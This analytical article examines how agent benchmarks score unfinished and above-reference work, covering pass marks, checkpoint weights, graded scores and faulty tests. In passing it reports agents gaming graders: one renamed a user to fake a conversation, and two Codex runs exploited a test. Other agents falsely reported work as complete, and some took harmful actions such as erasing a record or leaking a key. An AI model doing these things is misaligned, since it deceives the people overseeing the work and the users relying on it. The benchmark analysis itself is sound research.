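| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
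| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are based on 17 tasks. By the rule of three, an agent that fails all 17 could still have a true completion rate of up to about 18%, so the table can't show whether these agents have reached a hard limit or are close to completing some tasks.

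XLANG Lab states that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks, but gives no breakdown by length. Another of its results suggests this applies only to the stronger agents. On 76.3% of tasks that take people more than two hours, the average partial score across five models was below 0.3. Two of those models averaged about 22% on the whole benchmark, which pulls the five-model average down.

Task length explains less of the difficulty here than on METR's software tasks. Even among tasks that take people under 30 minutes, the five models had an average score below 0.3 on 44.4%. In one hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

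### Testing the simple model

Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and the agent passes each one independently with probability 54.8%. It would pass all 27 about once in 11 million runs. A completion rate of 20.6% would require a pass rate of about 94% per checkpoint, and the partial score would then be 94% too. The number of checkpoints varies between tasks, but that doesn't make the independence assumption fit the results. Even with only five checkpoints, the agent would complete the task just 5% of the time.

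The assumption that checkpoints are independent also fails at the low end of the scale. GPT-5.5's partial score was 49.5%, so about 95% of its runs would score between 30% and 70% if each task had 27 independent, equally weighted checkpoints. It actually completed 13% of the tasks and scored zero on 19%.

This is partly because some tasks are much easier for agents than others. Checkpoints in the same run can also pass or fail together, because a wrong file or an unsubmitted form can affect many of them. If every checkpoint in a task always had the same result, Opus 4.8's completion rate would equal its partial score of 54.8%. The actual rate lies between that and the near-zero rate expected if checkpoints were independent. With only one run per task, the results can't separate the effect of differences between tasks from that of shared causes within a run.

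Neither the completion rate nor the partial score can be calculated from the other. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.2% on the ten tasks whose requirements change partway through and 47.0% on the 30 that involve editing images, video or other media. It completed three of the ten and only two of the 30. Those counts are small, but a precise formula linking the two scores would predict nearly equal completion rates.

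### What kept agents from finishing

XLANG Lab's analysis of individual runs found that agents could usually operate the software and write code. They failed more often because they lost track of what the task required. Some forgot a file format or naming rule from the instructions, and others missed information that arrived later. In a purchase-order task, a manager's message raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier while the agent is working. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval, while GPT-5.5 overwrote a row it was supposed to leave unchanged.

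Agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In a visa application task, the bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked the user for a new certificate, while weaker agents submitted incomplete applications.

Many runs ended without the agent properly checking its work. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared the work finished in 83% of its runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 80%, according to labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people verified. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing errors.

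Agents lost some points through no fault of their own. Opus 4.7 handled the missing money in the visa task correctly, and XLANG Lab attributes the model's remaining lost credit to a grader fault. In about 40% of runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the labels also flag a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or grader recorded. Such faults lower the completion rate much more than the partial score. If each of 27 checkpoints independently rejected correct work 1% of the time, flawless runs would have an average partial score of 99% but a completion rate of only 76%.

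### Scores of newer models

In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported a completion rate of 21.2% and a partial score of 53.3% for Qwen-CUA-Max, almost the same as for Opus 4.8. By December, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had higher scores for several agents:

| Agent | Completion rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% |
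| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |

The leaderboard gives no reason for Opus 5 having two results at the same effort setting. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, warns that XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading between its June and August releases, so part of the improvement since June may come from those changes. Steel.dev also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9%, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that test.

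From Opus 4.8 to the higher Opus 5 result, the completion rate rose by 24 points and the partial score by 23. With the lower Opus 5 result, the gains were 11 and 14 points. Neither comparison shows the sudden jump that the simple model predicts. In that model, an agent with a partial score of 77.7% would complete only about 0.1% of tasks with 27 independent checkpoints, and nearly all the growth in completion would come later. The real tasks vary so much in difficulty that agents began finishing the easier ones while still doing badly on the rest.

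Organisations differ on which score to publish. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the completion rate, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that score separates them better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only a partial score for the new model, 72.6%, on the subset of tasks that work without internet access.

A partial score is easy to misread when it appears alone. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) took a 73% partial score for Simular's agent Sai to mean it could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help. Sai's completion rate was 28.25%, according to Steel.dev.

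### What a half-finished workflow is worth

XLANG Lab calls the completion rate its primary metric, even though it designed the checkpoints because pass/fail scoring was too coarse. The completion rate fits the lab's aim of measuring whether agents can do whole workflows, which matters most to someone who wants to hand a task to an agent.

The value of unfinished work depends on what is missing. One user who was afraid of spiders asked the agent to cover every spider in a game video with black. The agent's version scored 0.69, but in one scene it put the black box on the wrong side of the screen and left the spider visible. That user may find the video no better than the original. A model of a machine part scored 0.35, but an engineer might find it more useful because the holes and overall dimensions were mostly right and the main cylinder could still be corrected. The expense claim scored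 higher than either, but the agent had already submitted it with mistakes.

Unfinished work is also less useful if the agent doesn't say what is missing, because the user then has to check all of it. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 shorter tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best agent scored 98%. Agents that lost points had usually misread the screen, and they generally still reported the work as done.

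Failed runs also raise the cost of each completed task. Opus 4.8 with batching cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks but cost about $200 per task completed. Neither figure includes the time someone would spend checking which runs had succeeded.

Work can earn a full score and still be unsafe to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 1.0 on a programming task after uploading a project that still contained a secret access key. A separate safety check caught the leak, but the leak didn't affect the completion rate or the partial score.

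## Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: what the pass mark and the weights decide

OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if the run earns the full score. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which researchers at Tencent and several universities published in July 2026 and revised in October, uses a lower pass mark of 0.95. It also reports how many runs reach 1.0, so readers can see how much the pass rate depends on the mark.

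The benchmark has 46 tasks. Agents work by typing commands into a terminal and have 90 minutes for each task. One task is to find and fix hidden bugs in a processor design. Another is to act as a lawyer on four matters with about 600 documents. An average run takes 239 rounds of commands and costs about $11.

Li and colleagues weight a task's checkpoints equally by default but can give the final goal more weight. In games, a checkpoint can be the share of levels the agent wins. As in *OSWorld 2.0*, the grader tests the final state of the computer. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, so an agent can't score well by copying the expected answers from the tests it can see.

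### The same runs under five pass marks

The October revision covers 17 models with one run per task, or 782 runs in total. The published counts give these pass rates:

| Pass mark | Runs that pass | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 25 | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% |
| 0.5 | 223 | 28.5% |

Lowering the pass mark from 1.0 to 0.95 doubles the pass rate, and lowering it again to 0.75 nearly triples it. *AgencyBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, passes any task that earns 60% of the available score. With that mark, the pass rate on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would be between 18% and 29%.

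Grok 4.5, the strongest model, passed 13 tasks (28.3%) at a pass mark of 0.95 and nine (19.6%) at 1.0. Ten of the 17 models passed no tasks at 1.0, compared with two at 0.95. By the rule of three, a model that fails all 46 tasks could still have a true pass rate as high as about 6.5%.

The number of mistakes a pass mark of 0.95 allows depends on how the designers divided the task. With ten equally weighted pass/fail checkpoints, missing one gives a score of 0.9, so the agent has to pass all ten. With 20, it can miss one. The legal task has 70 stages, and if they all count equally, an agent can get three wrong and still pass.

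Most runs that missed the 0.95 pass mark still made some progress. That group made up 62.8% of all runs, and another 30.8% scored below 0.05.

Pass rates and average partial scores rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ties in pass rate explain little of the difference, because the correlation could have reached 0.98 even with them. With only 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Average partial scores also separate the four models that passed one task each, ranging from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2, but with one run per task, chance could account for a gap that small.

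### Whether near-misses predict later passes

Li and colleagues call a score from 0.75 up to 0.95 a near-miss, and they counted 90 near-misses against 50 passes. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five near-misses, including a 0.94 on a task about generating test inputs for software. Li and colleagues suggest that near-misses will show progress before pass rates do.

This is plausible if near-misses come from small random slips, because a slightly more reliable model would turn many of them into passes. It is less plausible if the last few checks are the hard part. On the legal task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, which looks more like a shared obstacle than separate slips.

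A good test would run successive models several times on the same tasks, with the same time limit and grader. If near-misses are an early signal, a new model should pass a larger share of the tasks its predecessor nearly passed than of the tasks on which its predecessor scored, say, 0.4. Near-misses would be useful for forecasting only if they also made predictions more accurate than the old pass rate alone does.

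The October results include several pairs of models from the same company, with passes counted at 0.95:

| Earlier model | Tasks passed | Average partial score | Later model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0.10 | Grok 4.5 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0.25 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.27 | GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 1 | 0.27–0.32 | Qwen3.7 Max | 2 |

Kimi K2.6's near-misses came before three passes by its successor, but the largest gain followed the lowest average score on the benchmark, Grok 4.20's 0.10. That average allows at most six near-misses, and only if Grok 4.20 scored almost nothing on every other task. In July, when Li and colleagues had tested 15 models, the best had passed 15.2% of tasks. Someone looking at Grok 4.20's partial scores would have had little reason to expect a later Grok model to nearly double that rate. Four pairs of models are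 too few to settle the question, but they don't support the idea that higher partial scores come before larger gains.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, tested 15 models on 77 tasks. They kept the 46 original tasks, repaired some, and added one optimisation task and 30 reconstruction tasks. In a reconstruction task, the agent sees how a piece of scientific or engineering software behaves in six situations, then must write a program that behaves the same way in three hidden ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of all tasks with a pass mark of 0.95 and 42.9% with a pass mark of 1.0, so the choice of mark affects its result less than it affects Grok 4.5's.

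Scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of the 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of the 47 non-reconstruction tasks in the second, but the time limit had risen from 90 minutes to three hours, and the researchers had fixed faults in the tasks and the grading software. In the second version, an agent that wrongly declared itself finished also had to continue, whereas in the first its run ended. The extra time probably helped, since about four in five unfinished runs in the first version were still going when time ran out.

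Within version 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran under the same conditions. The published averages imply that Sol's failed runs scored about 0.6 on the reconstruction tasks and about 0.4 on the others. Astra passed 24 reconstruction tasks to Sol's 18, but 13 of the other tasks to Sol's 14. Astra therefore improved on the group of tasks where Sol had seemed closer to finishing, as the early-signal idea predicts. But the two groups use different checkpoints, so a score of 0.6 in one may be no closer to a pass than 0.4 in the other.

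Version 2.0 also records each run's partial score every 30 minutes. Of 693 runs with a score at the half-hour mark, 60 reached 0.95 only later, and 38 runs did so after the first hour. An unfinished run can therefore become a pass if the agent has more time, so the time limit matters nearly as much as the pass mark. With a one-hour limit, Tencent's own model, Hunyuan hy4, would rank ninth instead of fourth.

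*T1* (2026) tests one model on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench at different stages of training. The results imply that its average partial score rose from 18.9 to 23.6 out of 100 after fine-tuning, then to 27.9 after reinforcement learning. These averages can't show whether the later versions passed the tasks that the earlier ones had nearly passed. To show that, the researchers would need to publish the scores for each task.

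### How partial scores can mislead

Some points are very easy to earn. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 tasks at a simulated software company. In one task, which is to set up a database server, the agent gets one of six points for downloading the code. In another, it gets one of five points for opening the right web page.

An agent may even earn credit without doing anything. Rupawalla checked how an agent that took no action would score on Bank-World's 50 tasks. On 45 of them, it would fail a mandatory requirement and score zero. On the other five, its maximum possible score would range from 0.67 to 0.90. These maximums assume that the language model judge accepts everything it assesses, so the real scores could be much lower. But for the maximum to reach 0.90, four-fifths of that task's automatic checks must pass before the agent has started. Such checks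 probably test that the agent has not done something forbidden.

The same concern applies to the reconstruction tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, which award credit in six stages. Runs averaged 0.653 on this scale but 0.221 under pass/fail scoring, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that pass/fail scores discard substantial progress. The two averages imply that failed runs averaged about 0.55. How much progress that represents depends on how difficult the early stages are, because easy early stages would also produce a high average.

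Weights are partly a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues assigned points by each checkpoint's importance, and someone who had not designed the tasks checked the scores for consistency. Yet the server task gives three points for building the program because that step is difficult. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) also criticises TheAgentCompany for often having fewer than three checkpoints per task, with many points on each, which makes it hard to see where a run failed. The paper's own tasks have three to five checkpoints.

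The weights also determine how much a harmful mistake lowers the score. In one Bank-World task, agents update the file on an equipment loan. In seven of eight runs, Gemini 4 Argon replaced a review note, erasing the record that supporting documents were already attached for a colleague's decision. The requirement it broke is worth only 7% of the score. Gemini's average on the task was 0.939, which matches seven scores of 0.93 and one perfect score.

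Partial credit can also reward work that is useless until someone finishes or corrects it. In another Bank-World task, the agent divides $40,000 among three business partners. Fifteen of the 32 runs paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. A checkpoint for the total would have given these runs credit. Bank-World avoids this by checking each partner's payment.

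The chess task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has a related problem. The agent plays an engine stronger than any human and earns more credit the longer it survives, so its score can rise a long way without the agent getting closer to winning.

Agents can also get credit by tricking the grader. In TheAgentCompany, one agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask for information, so it renamed another user to match. A grader that checked only the name on the conversation would have accepted this. Partial scoring creates more opportunities for such tricks, because each checkpoint offers credit. Terminal-Bench 3.0 reduces the risk by running its grader in a separate container that the agent can't reach. In version 2.0, grading during a run could expose hidden test data to the agent, so Li and colleagues also isolated the grader and checked successful runs for signs that the agent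 had accessed the grader's files.

### Three rules for unfinished work

Each of the three benchmarks has a rule that limits how much credit an unfinished run can earn. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench can give extra weight to the final goal. TheAgentCompany reserves half the score for completing the task:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × completion

Completion is the run's pass/fail score, 1 or 0. In an example from Xu et al., an agent has to update a project plan, notify colleagues and write a report. It earns four of the eight available points, so its score is 0.25. The third rule, used by Bank-World, gives zero to any run that fails a mandatory requirement.

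Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier. The five checkpoints are to find the invoice, work out the amount, get a manager's approval, make the payment and record it. One agent does everything except get approval. Another gets approval but stops before making the payment.

| Rule | Paid without approval | Stopped before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Four times the weight on the payment | 0.875 | 0.375 |
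| TheAgentCompany's completion bonus | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Bank-World's rule, with approval mandatory | 0 | 0.60 |
| Bank-World's rule, with approval and payment mandatory | 0 | 0 |

Putting extra weight on the final goal makes the result worse here, because the run that makes the unauthorised payment reaches that goal and its score rises from 0.80 to 0.875. The completion bonus halves both scores but still ranks that run first. Bank-World's rule ranks the safer run first only if making the payment isn't also mandatory.

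All 25 of Bank-World's single-turn tasks require both a correct main decision and the actions that follow from it. Only 130 of its 1,600 runs (8%) ended with partial credit, so the scores are close to pass/fail. Rupawalla therefore also keeps the results for each requirement.

The completion bonus also brings back part of the jump in score at completion that partial scoring is supposed to remove. On a task with eight one-point checkpoints, the seventh point adds 0.06 to the score and the eighth adds 0.56. The combined score understates partial progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of TheAgentCompany's tasks and scored 39.3%, so it earned an average of 48.3% of the points. Its unfinished runs earned about 26% of their points on average.

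*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, uses a fourth rule. A checkpoint counts as failed if one it depends on fails. In the supplier example, the payment depends on the approval and the record depends on the payment, so the unauthorised run gets credit only for finding the invoice and working out the amount, and scores 0.40. The run that stopped before paying still scores 0.60. This rule ranks the two runs sensibly and keeps some detail about each, provided the designers identified the dependencies correctly, though a bank might still want the unauthorised run to score zero.

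## Scoring the same runs again: progress above the pass mark

The partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench are capped at 1. That suits a task like an expense claim, which can't be improved once it is correct. But a program can usually run faster and a delivery route can often be shorter, so two agents with full marks on such tasks may have produced work of very different quality. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, November 2026) re-scored published runs from existing benchmarks to measure how much this matters.

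### Three rules for one run

Each rule compares a run with a reference, such as an expert's solution or the median human contestant's result. The pass/fail rule gives 1 to a run that reaches the reference and 0 to any other. The capped rule adds partial credit for coming close, but no extra credit for beating the reference. The graded rule also rewards results better than the reference.

The graded rule needs a baseline too, a weak result that earns nothing. Let J be the quantity that the task measures, such as speed. Then

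graded score = ln(J ÷ baseline) ÷ ln(reference ÷ baseline)

Dong, Zhan and Hu derive the logarithm by requiring that credits for combined speedups add. If one change doubles a program's speed and another triples it, the sixfold gain should earn the sum of the two separate credits. They keep the score between 0 and 3, and a run that fails the benchmark's validity check gets 0.

Suppose an expert made a program twice as fast:

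| Agent's speed-up | Pass/fail | Capped | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 times | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Dong, Zhan and Hu compare the rules by counting tiers, which are groups of agents that the benchmark cannot tell apart. They go down the ranking and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the current tier's leader, using a test that keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) group agents in a similar way and warn that agents in the same tier are not necessarily equal, because the benchmark may have too few tasks to show the difference.

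### ALE-Bench under each rule

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 past contests from the Japanese company AtCoder into a benchmark. One contest asks for a program that chooses delivery requests and plans a short route, visiting each pickup before its drop-off. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so scores can keep rising after agents beat the best people. The benchmark's performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500, depends on where a result would have ranked among the human contestants, who average about 1,260.

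Dong, Zhan and Hu re-scored the results of 145 models. Average performance, the official score, separates the top ten into three tiers. Pass/fail scoring against the median human puts all ten in one tier, because five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and their scores can barely rise. The capped score also puts them in one tier. Across all the models, 47.8% of runs beat the median human, and pass/fail and capped scoring both ignore the margin.

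The graded score restores the three tiers. A rule that stays pass/fail below the reference and gives credit only for the margin above it also restores them, which confirms that the missing information was in that margin. With only 40 contests, the evidence is strong for at least two tiers but weaker for a third.

A looser pass mark hides even more. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page records only whether each submission was accepted, and by that measure OpenAI's small o4-mini model scores 98% while the much newer Claude Fable 5 scores 96%. Nearly all of o4-mini's programs were valid, but its average performance in Imajuku and colleagues' tests was 841, well below the average contestant's.

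### Raising the pass mark

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically tied near the highest score yet observed. They found saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. The usual response is to build a harder version. On ALE-Bench, Dong, Zhan and Hu could imitate that by moving the pass mark while keeping the contests the same. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later:

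| Scoring rule | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models scoring zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Capped score | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per contest | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

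Beating the contest winner is a very high standard. Sakana AI reports that in December 2025 its agent became the first known to win one of these contests, against 804 people, after more than 4,700 calls to two models. When passing required beating the winner, 73% of the later models also scored zero on every contest.

A single pass mark can separate only models that sometimes reach it and sometimes miss it. Suppose average performance rises by 400 points with each generation, and a model's results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points across contests:

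| Generation | Average performance | Contests passed at a mark of 1,200 | Contests passed at a mark of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,400 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 1,800 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 2,200 | 100% | 25% |
| 6 | 2,600 | 100% | 75% |

With the lower pass mark, the models seem to achieve almost nothing at first, then improve sharply over three generations and level off. They seem to make no progress until the fourth generation if the higher mark is used. Performance rises by the same amount with each generation, so the sharp improvement and the plateau are both artefacts of the scoring.

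Moving to the higher mark at generation four would also make later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones, because the same model's score would fall from 98% to 2%. This problem is common. Dong, Zhan and Hu read 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, and found that only about a third of the agent benchmark results could be compared with those of the company's previous flagship. They propose fixing each baseline and reference at a stated date so that successive versions share a scale.

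The finding about pass marks rests mainly on ALE-Bench. A similar analysis of AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, supports it only weakly, and an analysis of MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, shows no such effect. Dong, Zhan and Hu also had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models, although the 32 with verified dates give the same tiers on their own.

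### When credit above the reference doesn't help

The graded score did not produce the finest ranking on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Models | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped | Tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 145 | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 18 | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 7 | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 27 | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
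| METR's tasks | 20 | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | – |

Dong, Zhan and Hu couldn't calculate a graded score for METR's tasks because few runs beat the human-level reference and METR's published scores stop at that level. On MLE-bench, where a run passes if it earns any medal, pass/fail scoring already separated the leading models. The graded score, which uses a gold medal as its reference, ranked them less clearly because of a few extreme results.

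Partial credit for runs below the expert reference helped most on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents must speed up real software without breaking it. In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) rejected pass/fail scoring because they expected results to bunch near 0% at first and near 100% later. But pass/fail scoring worked reasonably well for the seven models that Dong, Zhan and Hu re-scored, because over a third of the runs beat the expert.

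The official SWE-fficiency score is continuous, yet it put all seven models in one tier. It divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's on each task, then takes the harmonic mean, which weights very low results heavily. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks and fails the tenth, where the expert made the program 100 times faster. The failed task counts as 0.01, and the overall score is 10 ÷ (9 + 100), or 0.092. If the agent instead doubles the expert's speed-up on the other nine, its score rises only to 0.096.

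An ordinary average of unadjusted scores has the opposite weakness, because a few tasks can dominate it. On ALE-Bench, one contest's raw scores span four orders of magnitude. The top two of the 40 contests supplied 79% of the total with a linear scale, but 11% with the logarithmic scale.

The logarithm also needs its upper limit of 3. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original, so an agent that doubled the speed would score about 693 without a limit. Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend leaving out tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline. Their results changed little when the limits were somewhat different, but an evaluator who chose the formula after seeing the scores could still favour a particular model.

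### What Terminal-Bench measures and discards

Some pass/fail tests already measure a useful quantity. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, checks the time against a limit and records only whether the agent passed.

Dong, Zhan and Hu found 18 tasks of this kind and re-ran 13 of them with tests that also printed the quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs. Pass/fail scoring separated GPT-5.3 Codex from the others but left Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied.

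On a task about optimising investment portfolios, every run by those three models passed. The median speed-up was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two, about the same as the reference solution. On another task, recovering a machine-learning model, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across the re-run, 69% of passing runs beat the reference.

Using the measured quantities did little to help separate the models overall. A test that included them separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three under pass/fail scoring. The additional pair was Opus 5 and Gemini, and the difference between them was no longer significant when only passing runs were compared. With three runs per task, the large gaps on individual tasks are better established than any claim about which model is best overall.

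Whether those gaps matter depends on the user. Someone who only needs a query to finish within a second gains little from further speed, so the pass mark is enough for them. A company that runs the query a million times a day would care a great deal about a further tenfold speedup. The printed quantities were also useful for more than ranking, since two Codex runs that had passed by exploiting the test stood out for their unusual values.

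Many tasks have no quantity that can keep improving above the pass mark. A bug fix or a form, for example, usually has a correct final state and no further progress to reward. Dong, Zhan and Hu found no tasks with such a quantity in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. By the rule of three, the true share of such tasks in each benchmark could still be as high as 10 to 15%.

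### Errors in the tests

Faulty tests can also create an apparent plateau. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and an agent passes a task if its code change passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function name that the instructions never mention, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

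If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. In practice, that limit is not strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. Both the slowdown and the small gains models still made are therefore poor evidence about ability.

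Other tests are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified that rejected 19.78% of the previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents. One task required passwords to be converted to text, but the original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 faulty solutions passed. Under the stricter tests, the leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

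Dong, Zhan and Hu found that the share of wrongly accepted solutions varied by about two percentage points from agent to agent, more than the 0.2 to 0.4 points that typically separated neighbours in the ranking. The stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight, so the corrected order of neighbours is no more reliable than the old one. The correction did narrow the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to five.

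Even with better tests, few tasks would separate the leading agents. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 could separate any of them. Among the top 30, none of the 29 pairs of agents ranked next to each other differed significantly.

Wrongly failed runs are common on computer-use benchmarks too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. One OSWorld task required a battery percentage from a virtual machine that had no battery. They reviewed only failures, so their figure doesn't show how many passes were undeserved.

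Harder replacements can have the same faults. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. At least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks, because the sound ones make up only 70% of the benchmark. But broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if the models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, their pass rate on the sound tasks would still have risen from 33% to 72%.
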